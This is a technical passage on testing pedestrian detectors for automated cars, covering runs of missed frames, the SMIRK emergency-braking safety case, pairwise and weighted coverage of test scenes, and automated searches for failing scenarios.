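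These measures handle misses better than false alarms. A falsely detected pedestrian has no true position in the street, so Lyssenko and colleagues could not assign false alarms to their zones and left the problem to future work. Safety standards did not settle the choice of measure either. In 2021, Hoss and colleagues reviewed a version of UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products. They reported that it required at least the rates of misses and false alarms and left any other measures to the manufacturer.

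### Runs of missed frames

A detector has many chances to find the same person as the car approaches. If it misses someone 40 metres ahead in one image and finds them in the next, a car doing 50 km/h on a dry road still has ample room to stop. Many systems also pass the detections to a tracker, a program that links them across images and can fill in a short gap in detections by predicting where the person has moved.

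A run of misses is more serious than a single miss because the car travels further before it brakes. At speed *v* and *f* images per second, *k* misses in a row add *k·v/f* metres to the stopping distance. At 50 km/h and ten images per second, each miss adds 1.4 metres and five add 6.9, the same distance as the delay assumed above adds. If the run begins when the car is 21 metres from the person, the last point at which it could have stopped on the dry road, five misses mean that the car hits the person at about 35 km/h.

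Whatever makes a detector miss a pedestrian in one image is likely to make it miss them in the next, because the pedestrian wears the same coat and often stands in front of the same wall. Long runs of misses are therefore more likely than if each miss were independent, in which case a detector that missed one image in ten would miss five in a row only once in 100,000 tries. A tracker can't fill in the misses for a pedestrian the detector has never found. In the 2022 experiment by Lyssenko and colleagues, some dangerous misses remained even after tracking.

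### From a hazard to requirements in SMIRK

The developers of SMIRK, the emergency-braking system for an empty rural road, are among the few who have published every step from a hazard to test results. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and they warn against using it in a real car. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents SMIRK's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a specified use. The team followed AMLAS, a University of York framework for machine-learning components that calls for 34 documents.

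SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead and calculates the time to collision. If this is below 4 seconds, a YOLOv5 detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A filter then compares the detected region with the training images and rejects it if it looks too different. If the object passes this filter and a few plausibility rules, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can. At 70 km/h, the highest speed in SMIRK's operational design domain, a car covers 78 metres in 4 seconds, which is consistent with the 80-metre limit in most of the requirements.

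The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team judged somewhat less severe but nearly impossible for the driver to counteract. The team therefore set a much stricter limit for false alarms than for misses. This reasoning depends on an attentive driver and would not apply to a driverless car.

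The team turned these hazards into numerical requirements and tested the detector against them on 208,884 simulated images. Engineers who had not developed the detector ran the tests, using three 3D models of people that were new to the detector: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker.

| Requirement | Detector alone | Detector with filter |
|---|---|---|
| finds at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
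| misses at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| at most 0.1 false alarms per 100 images within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| at most 1% of five-image sequences contain two or more misses within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector produces too many false alarms without the filter, but fails the requirement on repeated misses with it. The filter cut false alarms within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK meets all its requirements because their results tables use a limit of 3% for repeated misses, while the written requirement allows only 1%.

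The misses also cluster in time. With the filter, SMIRK missed about 2% of the pedestrians within 80 metres. If these misses were independent, about 0.4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more misses, but the observed share is six times as high. Once the filter has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it, which can only lengthen runs of misses.

Even the stricter limit of 1% would permit dangerous runs of misses. The test covered about 152,000 overlapping sequences, so roughly 1,520 could contain repeated misses. Missing one person for three seconds affects only 32 sequences, so SMIRK could miss 47 people for three seconds each and still pass. A limit on the longest run of misses for any one person would prevent this.

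Some of the other numbers have little to do with braking. The team adapted its requirements from earlier work on pedestrian crossings. It took the 93% figure from a worked example in AMLAS, then checked that it was feasible for SMIRK. The 4-second threshold came from an earlier system, but the team checked it against braking distances at different speeds.

### SMIRK's results by slice

The team also reported results for slices, subsets of the data that share a property. The miss rates below follow from its published counts:

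| Slice | Detector alone | Detector with filter |
|---|---|---|
| all pedestrians | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| closer than 50 m | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| 50 to 80 m | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| running | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| walking | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| at the edge of the image | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| woman | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| construction worker | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| child | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The child has the highest miss rate of the three people, but 4,035 of the 4,329 misses with the filter occurred more than 80 metres away, where the child covers only a few pixels. Within 80 metres, the child's miss rate is 0.6%. The filter added 2,546 misses for the construction worker, all closer than 50 metres, so his miss rate within 80 metres is about 5%. A team that looked only at the overall rates would try to improve detection of the child, although the worker is in more danger.

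Borg and colleagues don't explain why the filter rejected the worker. It was trained on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so his work clothes may have differed too much from theirs. If so, a filter meant to prevent braking for false detections made the system worse at protecting someone who works on the road.

People at the edge of the image are a small but important group, because some of them are just entering the camera's view. Without the filter, the detector missed 165 of them. It also missed 165 people closer than 50 metres, so these are probably the same misses.

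### SMIRK in complete driving scenarios

The team then tested the whole system in 38 driving scenarios, 25 with pedestrians and 13 with plain shapes such as cubes and cones. It varied the car's speed and the starting point, distance and speed of the pedestrian or shape. For pedestrians, it also varied appearance and crossing angle. These values can be combined in 2,430 ways, and the 25 pedestrian scenarios include every pair of values. In every pedestrian scenario, SMIRK recognised the pedestrian in the first image after the TTC fell below 4 seconds. It never braked for a shape, and repeating the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% gave the same verdicts.

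With SMIRK running, the car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios. In one, a woman 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car had lost almost no speed when it hit her. Braking at 7 m/s² would take 18 metres to stop the car, and a half-second delay before braking would add another 8, so even a perfect detector could not have prevented this collision. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and SMIRK slowed the car from 11 to about 3 m/s before it hit them. Neither collision counted as a failed test, because the test only required SMIRK to start braking.

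These scenarios catch errors that single images cannot show, such as braking that starts too late. A box around only half a person also doesn't count as an error, since the car would be right to brake. But 25 runs are too few to reveal an uncommon fault. The construction worker appears in only four of them, and SMIRK braked for him every time. His higher miss rate showed up in the image tests because they included him more than 67,000 times.

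### Misses that matter at other speeds

Relevance filters can discard a miss whose cause would be dangerous at a higher speed. If a detector fails to recognise someone 8 metres ahead while the car is moving at 5 km/h, the time to collision (TTC) is almost 6 seconds, so a filter based on TTC discards the miss. At 30 km/h the same person would be about one second away, and the detector might miss them for the same reason, because the cause of a miss often doesn't depend on the car's speed.

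In their 2024 paper, Lyssenko and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and define a second zone for people within 20 metres whose TTC is above the threshold, because the car may still accelerate. This zone contains 1,126 pedestrians, seven times as many as the critical zone. The standard RetinaNet missed 12% of pedestrians in the critical zone and 21% in the second zone, or about 236 people, all of whom a filter based on TTC alone would have discarded.

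They also combine time and distance in one score for each pedestrian:

κ = (2κ_c + κ_d) / 3, with κ_c = 1 − (TTC/TTC_max)² and κ_d = 1 − (d/d_max)²

Each part of the score falls from 1 to 0 as the pedestrian approaches the limit beyond which they no longer count. Suppose the limits are 4 seconds and 40 metres. Someone 10 metres ahead of a slow-moving car, with a TTC above 4 seconds, scores 0 for time and 0.94 for distance, or 0.31 overall. Someone 35 metres away with a TTC of 3.5 seconds scores only 0.23. When the researchers weighted the training by distance alone, FCOS found as many critical pedestrians as with the combined score.

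In simulation, testers can run the detector once, keep every miss and then calculate which misses would be relevant at vehicle speeds of 30, 50 or 70 km/h, on dry and wet roads. This works because the metadata record where each person stood and, apart from motion blur, a single image looks the same at any speed. An automatic search can use the results to look for more dangerous scenes.

Keeping the full list also helps when the operational design domain changes. SMIRK's developers could reasonably set aside misses of the child beyond 80 metres because the car never exceeds 70 km/h and drives only in clear weather. If they extended the system to wet roads at 100 km/h, the stopping distance would grow to about 110 metres. SMIRK misses the child in about a quarter of the images beyond 80 metres, and many of those misses would then matter for safety.

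## Covering combinations of conditions with few tests

Testers can re-examine a miss only if they have rendered the scene, and they cannot render every scene. The Bosch box for a child crossing at a junction allows 9,216 scenes. At VALERIE's pace of 10 to 15 minutes per image, one machine would need 64 to 96 days to render them all. Adding clothing with five values and occlusion with three would multiply the total by 15, to 138,240 scenes, which would take roughly three to four years to render.

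Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, asks for less. Testers choose a small number *t* and require every combination of values of any *t* parameters to occur in at least one scene. With *t* = 2, known as pairwise testing, every time of day has to occur with every street condition somewhere in the set, and with every type of person, but no particular complete scene has to be there. Progress towards this goal is the t-wise coverage:

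t-wise coverage = (permitted combinations of *t* values that occur in at least one scene) / (all permitted combinations of *t* values)

Testers call a set that reaches 100% a covering array.

### Four scenes for three parameters

Suppose a tester wants to vary the light (day or night), the person (adult or child) and the coat (pale or dark). There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible scenes, but these four are enough for pairwise coverage:

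| Scene | Light | Person | Coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | adult | pale |
| 2 | day | child | dark |
| 3 | night | adult | dark |
| 4 | night | child | pale |

The three parameters form three couples, and each couple has four combinations of values, so there are 12 pairs to check:

| Light and person | Scene | Light and coat | Scene | Person and coat | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| day, adult | 1 | day, pale | 1 | adult, pale | 1 |
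| day, child | 2 | day, dark | 2 | child, dark | 2 |
| night, adult | 3 | night, dark | 3 | adult, dark | 3 |
| night, child | 4 | night, pale | 4 | child, pale | 4 |

Each scene contains three pairs, and no pair occurs twice. Three scenes could not do it, because light and person alone have four combinations.

If a detector misses everyone who wears a dark coat at night, scene 3 reveals the fault. A detector that misses only children in dark coats at night still passes all four tests, because the set contains a child at night, a dark coat at night and a child in a dark coat, but never all three conditions together.

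The saving grows with the number of parameters. A scene with *n* parameters has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parameters, which is 3 for three parameters, 45 for ten and 190 for twenty. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the example of 20 traffic conditions with three values each, which have about 3.5 billion complete combinations but only 1,710 pairs of values. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the number of tests in a covering array is proportional to *v*ᵗ log *n*, where *v* is the number of values per parameter and *t* is the size of the combinations covered (2 for pairs). Going from 10 two-valued parameters to 20 therefore adds about 30% to the number of tests, while the number of complete combinations grows a thousandfold. Raising *t* adds far more tests, since each step multiplies their number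 by about *v*.

### Twenty-one scenes out of 9,216

The ten dimensions of the Bosch box have 323 pairs of values. The reflection rule removes two of them and leaves 321. Gladisch and colleagues passed the model to PICT, an open-source program that generates covering arrays, and increased *t* from 2 to 8:

| *t* | Combinations to cover | Scenes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 21 |
| 3 | 2,217 | 73 |
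| 4 | 9,866 | 210 |
| 5 | 29,600 | 544 |
| 6 | 60,704 | 1,224 |
| 7 | 84,112 | 2,484 |
| 8 | 75,424 | 4,393 |

The 21 scenes that cover all pairs are close to the fewest possible. Five street conditions and four times of day make 20 combinations, and each needs its own scene, so no set can have fewer than 20. PICT found the 21 scenes in less than a second. VALERIE could render them on one machine in about four to five hours, and the 73 scenes that cover all triples in 12 to 18 hours.

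The Bosch team already had eight scenes of this junction from an earlier study of how sensitive results were to the environment. These scenes covered 175 of the 321 pairs (54.5%). PICT accepts existing tests as "seeds" and adds only the tests needed to cover the remaining pairs, which took 15 more scenes. The total of 23 is two more than a fresh set would need, but the team could keep its eight old scenes and their results.

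To see whether random scenes would do as well, the researchers drew 100 random sets of each size. Sets of 21 missed about 28 pairs on average, and sets of 50 missed about 3. Sets of 100 usually covered every pair, though some missed one or two. The last few pairs take the most scenes to find by chance. A given combination of street condition and time of day has a 1-in-20 chance of appearing in a random scene, so 21 random scenes miss it with probability 0.95²¹, or 34%, and 50 scenes miss it with probability 8%.

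A random set of 21 thus covers about 91% of the pairs, which is fairly good without planning. The researchers used these random draws to imitate unplanned recording, but recordings of real traffic would cover fewer pairs. The draws make an icy street at night as likely as a dry street at noon, whereas a recording car rarely meets ice.

### Adding a parameter later

A team that discovers a new hazard can add to its existing scenes instead of starting again. Suppose the four scenes above were all dry and the tester wants to add rain. Those scenes already cover every pair that includes dry weather, so the tester only needs to pair rain with each of the six other values. Two new scenes are enough, one with a child in a dark coat on a rainy night and one with an adult in a pale coat on a rainy day. The first also shows a child in a dark coat at night, a combination the original set left out. A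 fresh covering array for four two-valued parameters needs five scenes instead of six, but the tester would have to render more new images.

The Bosch researchers faced the same trade-off when they added road friction to their 420 road scenes. By keeping the old scenes, they had to produce only 63 new ones, for a total of 483. A set built from scratch would have had only 420 scenes, but the team would have had to produce all of them. Old scenes can serve as seeds only if someone recorded the new property or can still determine it from the images.

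### A car that changes whether the pedestrian is found

Pairs are worth covering only if combinations cause misses that single conditions do not. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, show such a case with images of a pedestrian and a car. They used SqueezeDet, a small detector of that time, further trained on images from their own simulator. They changed only the type of car and the colours. The car and the pedestrian's trousers changed together from blue to white.

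With a blue car of the first type, the detector found both the pedestrian and the car. With a white car of the same type, it found the pedestrian but missed the car. When the researchers kept the car white but changed its type, the detector found the car but missed the pedestrian.

A tester who tried white only with the first car would conclude that the detector has trouble with white cars but not with pedestrians in white trousers. Both conclusions are wrong for the second car. A pairwise set avoids this mistake because it includes every combination of car type and colour.

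The four images illustrate the effect but are too few to measure it. The trousers and the car changed colour together, so the images don't show which change made the difference. The example does show that the object next to a pedestrian can affect whether a detector finds them. A domain model that describes only the pedestrian would have no parameter for that object.

### What ordinary software can teach about detectors

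The evidence for using small values of *t* comes mainly from conventional programs. NIST studied failures in many kinds of software and found that one or two factors triggered most of them, and that progressively fewer involved three or more. It has seen no failure that needed more than six. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule and concludes that if no failure involves more than *t* factors, testing all *t*-way combinations is in some sense as good as testing every possible combination.

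The condition is plausible for a program made of explicit rules. A faulty instruction that runs only "if it is night and the wipers are on" will run in any test with both, whatever the other settings are. A detector instead computes a confidence score from the whole image, and many small disadvantages can add up. Suppose a pedestrian in ideal conditions scores 0.85, the threshold is 0.5, and darkness, a dark coat, a hidden lower body and a busy background each lower the score by 0.1. With any three of these, the score is 0.55 and the detector still reports the pedestrian, but with all four it falls to 0.45 and the detector doesn't. Tests chosen to cover every pair or triple of conditions may therefore miss this failure.

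A pairwise set may still find a failure that requires four conditions together by chance. If each condition has two possible values, one random scene in 16 will have all four, and a set of 21 random scenes has about a three in four chance of including such a scene. The chance is much lower when the parameters have many values. The Bosch box has 60 combinations of street condition, time of day and sky, and 21 scenes can cover at most 21 of them.

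Even in conventional software the rule does not always hold. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) measured how many deliberately inserted faults such tests found in industrial control software. On average, tests of all pairs found 52% of the faults, tests of all triples 57%, and tests of all four-way combinations 60%. The paper calls the results inconclusive and notes that the behaviour of such programs also depends on timing and on choosing the right continuous values. Still, the results suggest that raising *t* is not always the solution.

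In pedestrian scenes, distance, sun angle and street lighting are continuous. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that testers must first divide such factors into a finite set of values. If a tester divides distance at 20 and 40 metres and renders the middle range only at 25, a detector that fails from 33 metres onwards can pass the tests for that range, and every pair that includes the range will still count as covered.

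Researchers have applied the method to neural networks without settling this question. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes several such tools. DeepCT covers combinations of active neurons, LV-CIT covers combinations of labels that can occur in one picture, and CIT4DNN covers regions of a compressed representation learned by another network. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that earlier work of this kind aimed for diverse inputs and coverage rather than modelling how interactions affect the network's behaviour. Gladisch and colleagues likewise report how many pairs their scenes cover, but not how many pedestrians a detector misses in them.

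### One image is not a miss rate

Coverage records whether a combination occurs, so one image is enough to tick it off. A detector can pass that image and still miss many other people in the same conditions. If it misses a fraction *p* of the pedestrians in some combination, *n* independent images reveal at least one miss with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the miss rate is 30%, a tester has a 30% chance of seeing at least one miss with one image, 83% with five and 97% with ten. If the miss rate is 5%, the tester needs 59 images for a 95% chance. SMIRK's pairwise scenarios included the construction worker only four times. The detector's miss rate for him was about 5%, so four independent images would have an 81% chance of showing no miss.

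A covering array repeats most pairs. The 21 Bosch scenes contain 21 × 45 = 945 pairs, so each of the 321 distinct pairs occurs about three times on average. Pairs of two-valued parameters occur more often, while most pairs of street condition and time of day occur only once. The other eight parameters change from one occurrence to the next, which protects against a lucky result in a single setting. But three images are far too few to estimate a pair's miss rate. A miss also doesn't show which of the 45 pairs in the scene caused it, if any did.

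### More factors, more images and weights for risk

Testers can raise *t* to catch failures that depend on more factors, but this requires more tests, as the Bosch table shows. They need not raise it for every parameter. For a scene in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, Tuncali and colleagues required all triples for the four parameters they considered most critical: the car's speed, its position in the lane, the pedestrian's speed and the model of the parked car. They required only pairs for the remaining parameters, mostly colours. The resulting set had 195 tests.

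The simulated car, driving by camera alone, collided in 67 of them. All 67 collisions came shortly after the camera system had missed an object or misjudged its position. This does not prove that the errors caused the collisions, because the researchers had chosen speeds and distances that would also strain the brakes.

Instead of relying on a single image, testers can render several that differ in meaningful ways. Rendering the same scene again is useless because the detector will give the same answer. *ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), a tool for testing the planning software of automated cars, turns each abstract scenario into several concrete ones. For example, "cloudy" stands for a cloudiness between 0.3 and 1.0 and a fog value between 0 and 0.3, and the tool mostly draws random values from such ranges. For pedestrian detection, testers could also change the 3D model of the person,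 the exact position and the background.

Some combinations deserve more images than others. Cheng and colleagues let experts give every value a weight and multiply the weights to get the number of images that a combination requires. If *n* is the number of images that contain a combination and *w* is the number required, then

weighted coverage = sum of min(*n*, *w*) / sum of *w*

where both sums run over all permitted combinations. The minimum ensures that a surplus of easy daytime images cannot make up for missing night images.

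In the four-scene example, suppose night and child each have a weight of 3 and all other values have a weight of 1. The tester needs nine images of a child at night, three of an adult at night, three of a child by day and one of an adult by day. The requirements for all 12 pairs add up to 32. The four scenes provide one image for each pair, or 12 in total, so their weighted coverage is only 37.5% even though their pairwise coverage is complete. Reaching 100% takes at least 16 scenes. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2022) extended coverage measures in a similar way, to include how often a combination occurs as well as whether it occurs.

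Testers can use weights to select scenes according to their relevance to safety, for example by giving a high weight to people within the stopping distance. A weight of zero works like a constraint and carries the same risk of leaving out real situations.

All these remedies draw on the same limited number of images. With 1,224 images, the Bosch team could cover every six-way combination once or run almost 17 rounds of a smaller set that covers every triple. The first plan is better if misses depend on exact combinations of many factors, and the second is better if they occur with a certain probability under simpler conditions. Testers can get some of both benefits by using a different covering array for the triples in each round. Each triple then still appears in about 17 images, and the arrays together also cover many larger combinations.

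### Measured comparisons of fault-finding

Few experiments test whether pairwise sets find more faults in vision models than other sets of the same size. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) compared search methods on a complete simulated car with a camera-based detector. Their scene had 16 parameters and about 31 billion possible combinations of values, but 47 tests covered all 2,562 pairs of values. They ran each method 20 times, with 200 simulations per run, to look for borderline cases in which the car just hits or just misses something.

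Purely random tests did worst. Running the 47 pairwise tests and then using the other 153 simulations for random variations of the most promising ones came closer to the borderline, and a guided search from the same starting points came closer still. The covering array was therefore a useful starting point, but the better methods also concentrated on promising scenes, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from covering pairs.

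Wan and Wang (2026) isolate that effect in *M³-Test*, though for a different task. They tested four vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. They degraded the pictures in five ways, such as blur or noise, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gives 20 × 20 = 400 combinations to test per question. Because they ran all 400, they could work out afterwards what any smaller selection would have found.

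They kept only questions that a model answered correctly in the original form and after every change to the picture alone or the question alone. For the two Qwen models, the newest of the four, 26% to 29% of these questions still failed at least one joint test. The table gives the share of such vulnerable questions that 25 joint tests uncovered:

| Model | Random | Pairwise | Strongest changes first | Order learned from other models |
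|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46% | 51% | 61% | 66% |
| LLaVA | 40% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43% | 53% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL | 44% | 57% | 68% | 80% |

Averaged over 64 different sets, pairwise testing beat random testing by 6 to 15 percentage points but did worse than the simple rule of testing the strongest changes first. For every model, even the best of the 64 sets found fewer vulnerable questions than that rule. Wan and Wang explain that the failures occur at particular combinations of all four factors (the two kinds of change and their two strengths), which a pairwise set may not include.

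The comparison puts pairwise testing at a disadvantage, because the researchers had already removed every question that failed after a change to the picture or the text alone. A new pedestrian detector may well have simpler failures that pairs would reveal. Misspelt questions also have no counterpart in a street scene. Still, the result is a reason not to treat full pairwise coverage as evidence that few failures remain.

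Starting with the strongest changes can miss failures that occur under milder ones. Among the Qwen models' questions that passed all 25 tests at maximum strength, 11% to 14% failed at some milder combination. Similarly, a pedestrian test plan that began with the darkest, most distant and most hidden people might leave out reflective strips, which look like an easier condition than plain black clothing but stopped two cars from braking in the IIHS test.

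An order learned from other models' failures worked best, especially when tests were scarce. With only ten tests, it found about 70% of the vulnerable questions for the Qwen models, while running the strongest changes first found about 30%. With 200 tests, the methods hardly differed. Learning the order takes many test runs because it requires complete results for the earlier models, so it is worthwhile only for a team that already has them. A team that retrains its pedestrian detector every few months collects such results anyway. It could test the first version with a pairwise set, then use the recorded misses to order the tests for the next version.

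## Searching for failures automatically

An automatic search uses each result to choose the next scene, whereas a covering array fixes the list of scenes before the detector has run on any of them. The search program picks values for the scene parameters, renders the scene, runs the detector and computes a score for how close the detector came to failing. It then changes the values to try to bring the detector closer to failure, and repeats these steps until it reaches its limit on the number of simulations.

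### Scoring a near failure

A plain pass or fail gives the program little to go on. If the detector passes the first 50 scenes, all 50 results look the same, although it may have come close to missing someone in one of them. The score has to show such differences. For a simulated car that drives towards a pedestrian, a simple choice is

score = smallest distance between car and pedestrian during the run − safety margin

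With a margin of 0.5 metres, a car that passes the pedestrian at 1.8 metres scores 1.3, and a car that passes at 0.6 metres scores 0.1. Both meet the requirement, but the scene with the closer pass is the better place to look for a failure. A car that passes at 0.3 metres scores −0.2 and breaks the requirement, even though it hasn't touched anyone.

Tuncali and colleagues compute such scores automatically from requirements written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. If a condition must hold at every moment, the score is its lowest value during the run. If it must hold at least once within a time window, the score is its highest value in that window. If two conditions must both hold, the score is the lower of their two scores.

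The last rule also gives a score for a single image. A pedestrian counts as found if a box has both enough confidence and enough overlap, so for the best-matching box

score = min(confidence − *c*, IoU − 0.5)

Suppose the threshold *c* is 0.5 and the box has a confidence of 0.70 and an IoU of 0.52. The score is 0.02, because the confidence is easily high enough but the IoU barely is. A small change to the scene could make the detector miss this pedestrian.

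A search that only minimises this score will soon place the pedestrian 100 metres down the road, where misses are easy to produce and seldom matter. Testers can prevent this by restricting the search to safety-relevant pedestrians, for example those within the stopping distance.

### Single images and driving tests

Testers who score single images look only at the detector's output, so every failure they find is a failure of the detector. They can also reuse the images to test another detector, but they cannot tell whether the car would have recovered in time.

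In a closed-loop driving test, the detector's output controls a simulated car, and the car's movement determines what the camera records next. These tests can reveal faults that develop over time, such as the car slowing for a pedestrian and then accelerating too early. They can also hide missed detections, because a run may end without a collision even if the detector loses the pedestrian for a second.

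A collision in a driving test isn't necessarily the detector's fault either, since the planning software may have reacted badly or the collision may have been unavoidable. To separate these cases, Tuncali and colleagues wrote one requirement for perception alone: if an object is visible but undetected, the system must detect it within a set time. The system violates another requirement only if a collision follows shortly after such an error. Engineers can use this second requirement to find collisions worth investigating, though the perception error may not have caused them.

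### Grids, random scenes and the edge of detection

The simplest way to choose scenes is a grid, which combines a few fixed values of every parameter. Each added parameter multiplies the number of scenes, and a grid wastes tests when only some of the parameters matter. For example, if a tester varies distance and brightness but only distance affects detection, a ten-by-ten grid tries just ten distances in 100 scenes, while 100 random scenes try 100.

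Random sampling works well when failures are common. But if the detector fails in only 0.1% of the scenes the program can generate, 200 random scenes have an 18% chance of containing at least one failure. Random sampling is also the usual baseline for more elaborate searches, which have to find more failures with the same number of simulations.

Once the program has a scene in which the detector finds the pedestrian and a similar one in which it doesn't, it can locate the boundary between them more precisely. Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian at 20 metres and misses them at 40. The program renders the pedestrian at 30 metres. If the detector finds them, the boundary lies between 30 and 40 metres, and the program tries 35. Five such steps narrow the 20-metre gap to about 0.6 metres. The tester can then compare the boundary distance with the stopping distance.

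This halving assumes that once the detector loses the person, it won't detect them at any greater distance. But a detector may miss them at 33 metres, where a lamp post stands behind them, and detect them again at 36. The program would then find only one of the boundaries.

### A covering array followed by guided search

Sim-ATAV, the testing tool that Tuncali and colleagues published in 2019, uses the results of covering-array tests as starting points for a search. After the 195 covering-array tests of the parked-car scene, it takes scenes that the car passed with the lowest scores and uses simulated annealing to try to turn them into failures.

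Simulated annealing makes a small random change to the scene and keeps it if the score falls. Sometimes it also keeps a change that raises the score, because otherwise it could get stuck at a scene that every small change makes safer. In the standard version, it keeps a change that raises the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" *T* falls as the search goes on. At *T* = 1, it keeps a change that raises the score by 0.5 61% of the time, and at *T* = 0.1 less than 1% of the time.

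Tuncali and colleagues allowed up to 300 further simulations for each of three requirements:

| Requirement | Failures in the 195 covering-array tests | Further failures found by annealing |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 67 | 5 |
| Find a visible object within a set time | 65 | 8 |
| No collision soon after a perception error | 67 | 12 |

The annealing runs found far fewer failures per simulation than the covering array did, but they started from scenes that the car had passed, which made the task harder. For the collision requirement, annealing started from seven such scenes and found five new failures. The researchers did not run 300 random scenes for comparison. About a third of the covering-array tests ended in a collision, and at the same rate, 300 random scenes would produce about 100 collisions. In a scenario this dangerous, annealing is useful for showing how little has to change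 before a safe scene becomes a collision, but it is a poor way to find as many failures as possible.

### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search works on a group of scenes at once. It keeps the scenes scored as most dangerous, makes altered copies of them, tests the copies and repeats the selection. Many versions also combine two scenes, for example by taking the weather from one and the pedestrian's path from the other.

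Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, used this method on Apollo, the automated-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. A pedestrian crossed the road in front of the simulated car, and the program varied their path, speed and colour, the weather and the time of day. It tried to minimise

score = sum of distances to other road users − length of the car's journey − 1,000 × number of collisions

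The journey length keeps the program from favouring scenes in which the car hardly moves. The score adds up the distances at every time step, so it favours scenes in which the car stays fairly near the pedestrian throughout. It may rank a scene with one very close pass as less dangerous if the car is far away for the rest of the run.

Limited to 200 simulations of about ten seconds each, the evolutionary search found twice as many collisions as random testing. However, the simulator gave Apollo the true positions of all objects, so the tests did not include a camera detector, despite the paper's title. The collisions expose weaknesses in how Apollo reacts to a pedestrian whose position it already has.

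Many of the collisions also failed to recur when the researchers ran the same scene again, mainly because Apollo doesn't always behave the same way. A lucky or unlucky run can therefore steer any search towards the wrong scenes. Testers can repeat each failing scene several times and record how often it fails. The problem hardly arises with single images, since a detector normally gives the same output for the same image.

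Researchers have combined evolutionary search with machine learning to run fewer simulations. One way is to train a fast model, called a surrogate, to predict the score from the scene parameters. If the program generates 1,000 candidate scenes, it can simulate only the 100 that the surrogate predicts are most dangerous. Ben Abdessalem and her colleagues used neural networks as surrogates in 2016 to test a camera system that warns drivers of people and animals ahead in poor visibility. A surrogate can be wrong about scenes unlike its training data, so the program may skip failures there.

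Two years later, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, used decision trees instead. A decision tree divides the tested scenes by simple questions, such as whether the pedestrian is closer than 20 metres and whether it is foggy, to separate regions with many failures from regions with few. The program then creates new scenes in the dangerous regions. On an industrial automotive system, this method found 78% more distinct critical scenarios than an ordinary evolutionary search. Engineers can also read the tree's description of each dangerous region, which helps them explain the failures later.

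### Reinforcement learning

A program can also learn which scenes are dangerous through reinforcement learning. It makes a choice, receives a reward and adjusts itself so that choices with high rewards become more likely. Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020), in *Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation using a parameter optimisation technique*, trained a neural network to set up scenes at a pedestrian crossing in CARLA. The network chose the weather, the starting positions of the car and the pedestrian, and the pedestrian's speed and acceleration. A collision earned 0.25 points, while a small distance and a long period of risk each earned at most 0.01. The program updated the network after every 25 scenes.

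The average reward began to level off after about 1,500 of the 4,000 simulations. In one collision the network produced, the car slowed for someone walking at 1.24 metres per second, then accelerated again and hit them. A test of single images could not have shown this fault. The experiment left out sensor errors, so it too tested how the car reacts to people, not whether a detector finds them.

Karunakaran and colleagues present their method as more efficient than random or exhaustive search, but they ran neither. They estimate that an exhaustive search would need 248,832 scenes, although the values listed in their paper give only 100,000 combinations. Finding one collision also doesn't require trying every combination. If one scene in 100 led to a collision, random sampling would take about 100 simulations on average to find the first.

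Their program chose all the values before each run began. Reinforcement learning can also control a pedestrian or another car during the run, so that it reacts to what the tested car does. This can reveal failures that depend on timing, but it also makes unfair tests more likely, because a simulated pedestrian can learn to jump in front of the car at the last moment.

### Finding rare slices with generated images

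The searches described so far can only use what the simulator contains. If it has no 3D model of a person with an umbrella, a search cannot test whether the detector misses people with umbrellas. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, avoid this limit with PromptAttack, a method that uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures from written descriptions.

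The program starts with a list of properties and their values, much like a domain model. In the main experiment, the properties were the viewpoint, a minivan's size and colour, the weather and the background. Their values allow 18,720 combinations, which a covering array reduced to 1,230 while still including every combination of values for any three properties. The program turned each of the 1,230 into a sentence, and the image generator Stable Diffusion drew 16 pictures from it. An image classifier, a network that assigns one label to a whole picture, then labelled all 19,680 pictures. The program ranked the combinations by the median confidence in the correct label, because a few badly drawn pictures have little effect on a median. It does not use earlier results to choose later combinations, as a true search would.

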